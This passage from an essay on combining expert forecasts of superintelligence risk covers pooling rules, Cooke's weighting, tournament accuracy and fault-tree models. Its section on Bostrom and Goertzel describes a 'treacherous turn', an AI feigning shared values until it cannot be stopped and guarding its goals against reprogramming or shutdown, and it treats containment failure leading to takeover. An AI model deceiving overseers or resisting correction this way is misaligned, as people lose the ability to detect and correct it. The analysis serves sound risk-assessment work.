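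Results from the forecasting site Metaculus support the same conclusion. The table shows how each rule would have scored on 899 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so a lower score is better.

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 0.126 |

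The differences between these rules are small. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's score to 0.122, which is a bigger gain than any change of rule produced. The factor of 1.5 looks good partly because it was chosen to fit these same questions. Metaculus forecasts were too cautious before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards, so a factor that worked on the old questions may be too large for new ones.

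One theoretical reason extremizing often helps the mean is that averaging the forecasts of people with different information tends to give a result too close to the middle. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that a linear pool (a weighted average) of well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events to which they give 20% happen 20% of the time.

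In an older experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions with probabilities. The mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds did about equally well, but the answers were all between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ much.

None of these tests involved events with a probability near one in a million, where the choice of rule matters most for superintelligence. They also involved many separate questions, so a rule could be slightly wrong on each and still do well overall. Human extinction is a single question, and no one could score the forecasts if it happened.

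The mean seems the better default for deciding how much to spend on precautions, because expected losses are proportional to probability and the disagreement between experts on superintelligence looks more like a choice between rival models than noise around a common estimate. The analyst should also calculate the mean without the highest few answers, since one person's answer can account for most of it. The median better describes a typical expert's view. The geometric mean of odds would be more attractive if respondents had thought carefully about the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001%, but most surveys give little reason to believe they have.

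### Pooling whole distributions

For a quantity such as a date or a percentage, each expert can give a whole distribution instead of one number. A linear pool then averages the experts' probabilities for each possible value. If expert $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the pool's mean $\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_i$. An expert's average squared value is $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$, so with equal weights the variance of the pool is

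$\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_i(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2) - \mu^2 = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \mu)^2$

The terms on the right are the variance within each expert's distribution and the variance between experts, so a linear pool includes their disagreement as extra uncertainty.

Rules other than the linear pool can remove the disagreement between experts from the combined distribution. Suppose two experts have bell-shaped (normal) distributions centred on 10% and 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The linear pool has a variance of 50, but a geometric pool gives a single bell curve with a variance of only 25, the same as each expert's own. That curve peaks at 15%, which neither expert considered the most likely value.

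Murphy and colleagues calculated that 49% of the variance in LEAP was within experts and 51% was between them. They fitted a smooth curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and then mixed the curves. The experts gave no percentiles outside that range, so the tails depend on the type of curve.

The split between individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement among experts varied by question and date. For the share of American working hours that people will spend using generative AI, individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. Experts were less sure about the later date, but their disagreement grew even faster. For drugs discovered with AI, individual uncertainty rose from 41% of the variance for 2030 to 48% for 2040, so disagreement doesn't always make up a larger share of the variance in longer-range forecasts.

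On the working-hours question, pooling the experts' distributions also gave a wider range for 2030 than either the typical expert's own range or the spread of the experts' central forecasts. The pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6% between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The typical expert's range between the same percentiles was about 9% to 28%, and the middle half of the central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%.

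### One survey, three sets of dates

Analysts must also pool whole distributions to combine the answers to ESPAI's timing questions. Adamczewski re-analysed the 2023 answers, made four choices differently from Grace and colleagues, and rated his confidence that each was an improvement.

| Choice | Grace and colleagues | Adamczewski | Effect | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for each respondent | Gamma distribution | Flexible curve through all the points | Minimal | High |
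| Pooling rule | Mean of probabilities | Median | High | Very low |
| Questions about tasks and occupations | Separate results | One combined result | High | Moderate |
| Range of opinion | A random selection of individual curves | The middle half of all the curves | High | Very high |

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three points each respondent gave. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777. The fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers Adamczewski examined. But replacing the curves hardly changed the pooled result, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

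The pooling rule made much more difference. An analyst can average the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging the years fails because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. When respondents were asked in how many years all occupations would have a 50% chance of being automatable, their answers had a mean of about 784,000 years and a median of 70. The geometric mean of odds also fails, since many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%.

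This left the mean of the probabilities and the median. Adamczewski considers the mean reasonable and chose the median only because it gives the same curve in both directions. The median starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it, so it produces a more confident forecast. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The median can move from one cluster to the other when a few people change their answers.

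He combined the questions about tasks and occupations, weighting them equally, because he expected readers to remember only one headline date. He found seven academic works that quoted either result. Six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and one gave both. A combined figure makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument, but it also hides that two nearly equivalent questions got answers decades apart.

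| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Earlier method, tasks only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, occupations only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for occupations, slightly later than the 2110 in this comparison.)

The combined 80% date is earlier than both separate dates, which could not result from averaging the two separate curves. The change from the mean to the median explains most of this. A minority who think full automation may never happen can hold the mean below 80% for centuries, but they have little effect on the median once most people are nearly certain that it will have happened.

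All three rows describe what researchers thought in October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. They still show how much an analyst's choices can matter, since the 80% date moves by more than 700 years even though the answers are the same.

### Publishing the spread of opinion

Adamczewski was most confident about his advice to publish the spread of opinion beside the pooled curve. His pooled curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the pooled figure is 80% and the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. He shows only the middle half because a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

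He also recommends giving two dates instead of one, so that people don't mistake the 50% date for a prediction. A short summary could say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

The same advice works for the risk of catastrophe. For the five experts who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 20%. Their mean of 23.2% lies outside that range, so a reader who sees both can tell that a very high answer pulled the mean up.

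## Giving experts different weights

An equally weighted average treats an expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 90% as equally likely to be right. If one has a much better forecasting record, ignoring that record seems wasteful. Since the 1980s, Roger Cooke, who studies risk and expert judgement, has developed the best-known method for turning such records into weights. Analysts have used it to assess volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets. Superintelligence is a harder case because nobody has a record on anything closely resembling it.

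### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method, the "classical model", mainly deals with quantities, such as a rise in sea level. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the steps:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.
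2. For each question, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first number, and a 5% chance that it lies above the last.
3. A calibration score measures how well these percentages match what happened.
4. An information score measures how far the expert narrows down the answer. Someone who gives enormous ranges may be well calibrated but isn't much help.
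5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.
6. The analyst uses these weights in a linear pool of the experts' answers to the real questions.

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If $s_1, \dots, s_4$ are the shares of the $M$ true answers that fell in each range, the mismatch is

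$D = 2M\sum_{l} s_l \ln\dfrac{s_l}{p_l}$

The calibration score $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. Analysts take it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score for one question is

$I = \sum_{l} p_l \ln\dfrac{p_l}{r_l}$

where $r_l$ is the fraction of the whole span of possible answers that range $l$ covers. After averaging $I$ over the questions, the analyst gives expert $i$ the weight

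$w_i = \dfrac{C_i I_i}{\sum_k C_k I_k}$

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten test questions about percentages. For A, the numbers of true answers in each range, from lowest to highest, are 1, 4, 4 and 1. This gives a calibration score of 0.83, the best possible with ten questions. For B, the numbers are 1, 6, 2 and 1, which give a score of 0.39. A's percentiles are typically close together, such as 5, 15 and 25, while B's are further apart, such as 30, 50 and 70.

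| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.004 | 82% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.215 | 18% |

Both experts then forecast the share of working hours in which people will use AI in 2030. If A gives a 10% chance that this share will exceed 30%, and B gives a 40% chance, the weighted pool gives 0.82 × 10% + 0.18 × 40% ≈ 15%. Equal weights would give 25%.

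These weights look more precise than they are. Hanea and Nane get the same two calibration scores from a pair of experts who gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles. One scored lower only because four of their best guesses were exactly right, and the formula puts an exact hit in the range below the median. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the difference between their scores means little. But if their information scores were equal, the formula would give them weights of 68% and 32%.

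The cut-off deals with more serious failures. If six of the ten true answers fell outside an expert's 90% ranges, three on each side, and the other four were evenly split, the calibration score would be about 0.002, far below the 0.05 that analysts often treat as the minimum. Many studies choose the cut-off that gives the pool the best score, which can leave very few experts with any weight. In the eight-person panels simulated in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), almost all the weight went to one or two people.

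### Whether the weights improve on equal ones

In an early comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But they scored each pool by multiplying its calibration by its information, and the performance weights are set using the same product. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this may have automatically favoured Cooke's method.

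In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi ran a fairer test on 49 later studies. They set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored the pools on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. However, the overall score still multiplied calibration by a score for narrower ranges, and performance weights did better because their ranges were narrower. On calibration alone, equal weights were slightly ahead, with an average of 0.54 to 0.43. Someone whose main worry is false precision about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer equal weights.

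The same data give good reason to think that some experts really are better than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among imaginary experts 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The experts were also fairly poor at expressing uncertainty, since only 133 of the 516 passed the usual 5% test of calibration.

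It is much harder to tell which experts are good. In one of the studies, 20 experts gave judgments about ice sheets and answered 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 test questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

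Other researchers have found smaller gains. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models and finds that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but fragile when some were unreliable. Performance weights therefore seem more useful for finding and removing bad forecasters than for ranking good ones.

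### What could serve as test questions

According to Hanea and Nane, the best test questions ask for predictions about the same subject as the real question, and questions about past facts in a neighbouring subject are a last resort. For superintelligence, every available test question is about a neighbouring subject. The table lists some candidates.

| Possible test question | What a good record would suggest | What it would leave open |
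|---|---|---|
| What will the best model score on a given benchmark next year? | Good judgement about the speed of AI progress | Whether people could control a far more capable system |
| In what share of trials will the next leading model hide a broken rule from its monitors? | Good judgement about how AI systems misbehave | Whether a superintelligence would behave in the same way |
| How many countries will require safety tests before release by 2028? | Good judgement about governments | Whether the rules would survive a race between great powers |

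The second question is probably the most relevant, but few surveys include anything like it. Tetlock and colleagues describe the general difficulty as slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

The format of the test questions is also a problem. Hanea and Nane argue that test questions should take exactly the same form as the real ones, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. The real question here concerns a yes-or-no event with a small probability, but all the questions in the table ask for quantities. Cooke also proposed a version of his model for probabilities, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more test questions.

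Judging experts by their track records is especially hard when the probabilities are small. Suppose one expert gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another gives 1% to each. If none happens, the first expert looks better, because that result had a 90% chance on the first expert's figures and a 37% chance on the second's. But the ratio is only about 2.5, so even 100 questions would provide fairly weak evidence about which expert to trust on rare events.

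### Thirty-eight questions from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most direct evidence on whether short-term accuracy is useful for judging forecasts of long-term risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

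The overall parity hides some large differences between subjects:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Average probability given to the actual results on four measures of AI progress | 9.7% | 24.6% | |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
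| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In all of these rows, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. So their better results on AI may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change that happened to be right.

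Accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of catastrophe by 2100. Had they done so, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of every long-run risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. Weights shift an average only if they are related to the estimates, so weighting by short-run accuracy would leave the average roughly where it was. A method that puts nearly all the weight on one or two people would still move the average, but only to whatever those people happened to believe.

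Short-term skill may still matter despite the near-zero correlation, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise can hide a real relationship. A more basic problem is that short-term accuracy may not show skill at estimating the risk of extinction. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, and the same rule would be right about human extinction every year until the year it happened.

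Before these results came out, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gave three reasons for trusting superforecasters over domain experts on catastrophes. People with lower estimates of risk were better at predicting other people's answers, people with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and the little evidence on track records favoured superforecasters. The third reason is weaker now that the tournament has found the two groups similarly accurate. The first is also weaker than it sounds, since someone can predict other people's answers well without knowing whether those answers are right.

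### A Millennium Prize problem, fourteen years early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert that year gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

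About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, according to Quanta Magazine. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude (Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

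A single "yes" is modest evidence in favour of the experts who gave higher probabilities. An expert who said 81% gave the outcome 2.7 times as much probability as one who said 30%, so an analyst who had trusted the two equally should now give them weights of about 73% and 27%. A single "yes" can't show that 60% was a bad forecast, because events with a 60% chance should happen more often than not.

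The timing is more informative. An expert who gave 60% by 2040 and considered a solution equally likely every year would have given only about 6% to the first year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern elsewhere. LEAP's median expert had expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, but AI scored 94% in September 2026. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, had given only a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027. When over 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd judged that superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts were somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

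The same advances in AI produced the benchmark scores and both proofs, so these are not all separate successes for the people who expected fast progress. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have got all of them right without any special insight. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

The results affect estimates of the risk of catastrophe because they are evidence about the speed of progress. LEAP's median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who moves 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise their overall estimate by 0.2 × (10% − 2%) = 1.6 percentage points. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very weak evidence about whether the 10% is too high or too low, since that depends on whether people can control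 the systems that rapid progress would produce.

### How many independent experts there are

Experts can also be wrong together. They read the same papers, and the tournament's superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress and overestimated climate technology. If the errors of any two experts have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ experts is only as reliable as the average of

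$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$

independent ones. This follows from the earlier formula for how discussion affects the variance of an average, if one sets that variance equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$.

| Number of experts | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of $r = 0.3$ between experts, ESPAI's 2,778 respondents in 2023 provide about as much information as 3.3 independent experts, hardly more than a panel of 100 would provide. A panel of any size provides no more information than $1/r$ independent experts.

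An average of many forecasts can have a narrow sampling interval and still be inaccurate, because the interval leaves out errors that respondents share. Suppose each respondent's forecast of when HLMI will arrive has an error with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the errors of all 2,778 respondents are independent, the 95% interval is about half a year either side of the average. If the correlation between any two respondents' errors is 0.3, the interval is about 16 years either side.

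The 0.3 is an illustration. Nobody can measure $r$ from the answers to one question, because a shared error moves all the answers in the same direction and doesn't widen their spread. An analyst could estimate $r$ from many questions with known answers, though the estimate might not apply to questions about catastrophe.

The formula also applies to test questions. Four questions about AI progress whose results have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.6 independent questions, so answering all four correctly is weak evidence of an expert's forecasting skill.

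### Weights for arguments, groups and individuals

Without a good test of individual accuracy, an analyst could give more weight to experts with better arguments. But somebody has to judge the arguments, and the choice can largely determine the answer. The invented profession of 1,000 researchers held three positions, with risks of 1%, 10% and 50%:

| Weights for the three positions | Combined risk |
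|---|---|
| By number of supporters (60%, 30%, 10%) | 8.6% |
| Equal | 20% |
| By an analyst who finds the third argument as strong as the other two together (25%, 25%, 50%) | 28% |

The analyst behind the last row effectively has more influence than any expert on the panel. It would help if several people with opposing views rated the arguments without seeing who made them or what risk they imply. If the ratings still differ widely, the analyst should publish a separate result for each rater.

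Weighting by group partly corrects for shared errors. Suppose 90 experts belong to one school of thought and 10 to another, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each school and none between the two. The 90 are then worth about 1.98 independent experts and the 10 about 1.82. If individuals in both schools are equally reliable, the best weights for the two schools are 52% and 48%. This is a good reason not to let the largest group dominate. The weights also depend on how the analyst draws the groups, since splitting one school in two would raise its total weight.

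The weight given to each group greatly affects estimates of catastrophe. The tournament's median for extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Weighting these figures equally gives 1.7%, while giving superforecasters 80% of the weight gives 0.9%. The 38 resolved questions don't justify favouring either group on a question about extinction, so equal weights seem reasonable, with both medians published alongside the combined estimate.

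With equal weights within a group, the analyst doesn't have to estimate anything, and so can't add the kind of instability that appeared in the ice-sheet study. Equal weights are also hard to manipulate once the panel is fixed. Cooke and colleagues object that equal weighting assumes that differences between experts are just noise, which their data show is often false. This objection is strong when experts have answered relevant test questions. No such questions exist yet for the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence, so any unequal weights would mostly reflect the analyst's own opinion.

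An analyst can still use track records where they apply. Forecasters who have predicted AI benchmark results well could get more weight on how soon superintelligence will arrive, while everyone gets equal weight on whether people could control it.

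## Combining views through a model of how catastrophe happens

An expert's probability of catastrophe combines beliefs about several events, such as whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether it would obey. Pooling the final probabilities doesn't show which of these beliefs the experts disagree about. An analyst can find out by combining views on each event separately, as Baum and colleagues did in 2017 for Bostrom and Goertzel. As far as they knew, nobody had used the method on superintelligence before.

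### Six events that must all occur

Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches down into the events that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. Events in the tree meet at "gates". An AND gate requires every event to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. If two independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the combined probability is 1% at an AND gate and 19% at an OR gate.

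The tree comes from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, who left out probabilities because many of them were highly uncertain. It covers a single route to disaster, in which a "seed" AI improves itself again and again until it is a superintelligence that can take over the world. Six things have to be true:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
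2. People build a seed AI that does this.
3. Containment fails. Containment is anything that stops the AI from becoming powerful enough to dominate the world, including limits on its self-improvement and other AIs that hold it back.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nobody deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The first three events give the AI the power to cause a catastrophe, and the last three lead it to use that power. All the gates are AND gates, so the probability of catastrophe is

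$P = P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3 \times P_4 \times P_5 \times P_6$

Each probability should be conditional on the earlier events having happened. For example, $P_3$ is the chance that containment fails if people have built a seed AI.

Fault trees work well for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues warn that listing failures is much harder for AI systems, which work in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that nobody specified in advance.

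### Where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the fourth and fifth events, and about whether people could detect bad values in an AI, which affects the third.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would detect a dangerous AI in time. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn". A weak AI does simple, useful tasks, so nobody notices that its values differ from ours. As it becomes more intelligent, it realises that people would reprogram it or switch it off if they knew, so it pretends to share their values until it is too strong to stop. Goertzel doubts that the pretence would work, because lies quickly become hard to keep consistent. He expects an AI less intelligent than its developers to do something visibly bad before it has learned that people would object and how to fool them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". They add that even clumsy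 deception can succeed if nobody is checking, so detection also depends on how hard people look.

Bostrom also thinks it would be very hard to give an AI good values, because a goal such as calculating the digits of pi is far simpler than anything resembling human values and therefore easier to build in. Goertzel draws on a reply by the researcher Kaj Sotala, who accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but points out that AIs are getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues add that good values need only be easier to achieve than world domination. They argue that nearly all humans have acceptable values but almost none could take over the world, though they accept that AI minds may be too different from ours for this comparison to hold.

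The last disagreement is about whether an AI with bad values would keep them. Bostrom argues that an AI has a reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on universal values such as joy, growth and choice. This would make a good outcome more likely, but he thinks such values could be abstract enough to permit things we would find abhorrent.

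### Turning the arguments into numbers

Baum and colleagues chose all the numbers themselves, both the probabilities they thought fitted Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments and the plausibility weights used to combine them. Goertzel commented on a draft, but the figures for "Bostrom" and "Goertzel" are still other people's readings of their work.

| Event | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight for Bostrom | Weight for Goertzel | Weighted probability |
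|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | | | 0.25 |

Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1. Bostrom's arguments then give 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51, and Goertzel's give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Baum and colleagues combine the two views with a linear pool at each step. For containment this gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the product of the three pooled probabilities is about 0.25. Equal weights would give 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26. The two results are close because Baum and colleagues give more weight to the more reassuring view on two of the events and to the more alarming view on the other.

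The fivefold difference between Bostrom's 0.51 and Goertzel's 0.10 is the product of smaller differences at three steps in the model. Bostrom's probability of failure is 1.2 times Goertzel's for containment, 2.25 times for giving an AI safe goals and 1.9 times for the AI developing safe goals on its own. The containment figures are close because detecting bad values is only one part of containment.

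This limits how much the debate about deception can affect the result. Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on deception partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near outwitting people with complex lies. A reader who thinks newer systems have weakened this argument could swap the two weights for containment, but the overall risk would rise only from 25% to 29%. Someone who thinks undetected deception would nearly always defeat containment would also need to change the 0.6.

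### Pooling each step or pooling the final answers

With equal weights, pooling the experts' probabilities at each step gives a risk of 0.26. Calculating the risk on each expert's view first, then averaging the results of 0.51 and 0.10, gives 0.31. Both methods weight Bostrom and Goertzel equally, but they rest on different assumptions about how often either expert is right about several steps at once.

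Averaging the final answers amounts to assuming that one of the two experts is right about everything. Pooling each step assumes that which expert is right about one event is independent of which is right about the others, so it includes all eight combinations of their answers. With equal weights, each combination gets one eighth, and the average risk is 0.26.

For two events, suppose one expert gives probabilities $a_1$ and $b_1$, and the other gives $a_2$ and $b_2$. The average of their products exceeds the product of their averages by

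$\dfrac{(a_1 - a_2)(b_1 - b_2)}{4}$

For Bostrom's and Goertzel's figures on the two events about goals, this difference is (0.9 − 0.4) × (0.95 − 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.056. It is positive because Bostrom is more pessimistic about both events.

If each expert is more pessimistic about a different event, pooling their estimates for each step gives a higher result than pooling their overall estimates, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose a catastrophe requires two events. One expert gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Both put the overall risk at 9%, but pooling each step gives 50% × 50% = 25%, nearly three times as high.

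Neither method is always right. Bostrom's answers may all depend on one belief, that AI minds will be hard to understand and shape. If so, evidence that he is right about one event is also evidence that he is right about the others, and the answer should be closer to 0.31. An analyst who gives a 50% chance that the three disagreements depend entirely on this belief, and otherwise treats them as independent, would get about 0.28.

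The main advantage of pooling experts' estimates for each step is that the analyst can favor different experts on different events, as Baum and colleagues did. Pooling only their final probabilities allows just one weight per expert.

### What the 25% leaves out

Setting three of the probabilities to 1 raises the result. Baum and colleagues thought 1 was roughly right for the possibility of superintelligence and for the failure of deterrence, but they considered it far from certain that anyone would build a seed AI. Halving that probability halves the risk, from 25% to about 13%. The 25% is therefore better read as the risk if people build a seed AI and the other two assumptions hold.

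Baum and colleagues chose the other numbers with little effort and thought these could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Large errors are more likely to make the 25% too high than too low. Raising the 0.55 for unsafe goals to its maximum of 1 would less than double the risk, while lowering it to 0.0055 would divide the risk by 100. The model also leaves out positions that neither Bostrom nor Goertzel holds, and including them could raise or lower the estimate.

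The tree describes one AI, but people may build many. If three were built, each with an independent 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause one is 58%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since developers copy one another's methods and the first superintelligence might suppress the rest. Baum and colleagues left the effect of multiple systems to future research.

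### Carlsmith's six steps and his reviewers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits a similar catastrophe, in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070, into six steps and gives Carlsmith's own probability for each. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand how gaining power would help them. The argument doesn't require an AI that rapidly improves itself.

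Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the report. Twelve of them publicly gave an estimate of the overall risk. The table includes the nine reviewers who gave a number for every step. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, mean | Superforecasters, median |
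|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 62% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 67% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 52% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 58% | 25% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 53% | 5% |
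| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 84% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the last three. They expected developers to have difficulty making safe systems but thought society would probably contain the damage. Their 40% for the last step is less of a forecast, because whether the loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question about values.

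Carlsmith was unsure of his own numbers. His result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high estimates for the steps, and he wrote that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022, his central estimate had risen above 10%.

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were 2% or lower. The combined estimate depends on whether one pools the steps or the final answers. Averaging the nine reviewers' probabilities at each step and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, twice as much.

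The difference comes mostly from reviewers who were pessimistic throughout. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave at least 75% to every step, and his six numbers multiply to 44%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third step and 0.5% to the fifth. Averaging each step separately combines Kokotajlo's answers on some steps with Thorstad's on others, creating positions that neither holds. The average of the nine final answers better summarizes what the reviewers believed, though nearly five of its 11.2 percentage points come from Kokotajlo.

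### Whether multiplying steps understates the risk

Critics object that long chains of probabilities tend to give answers that are too low, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it can happen.

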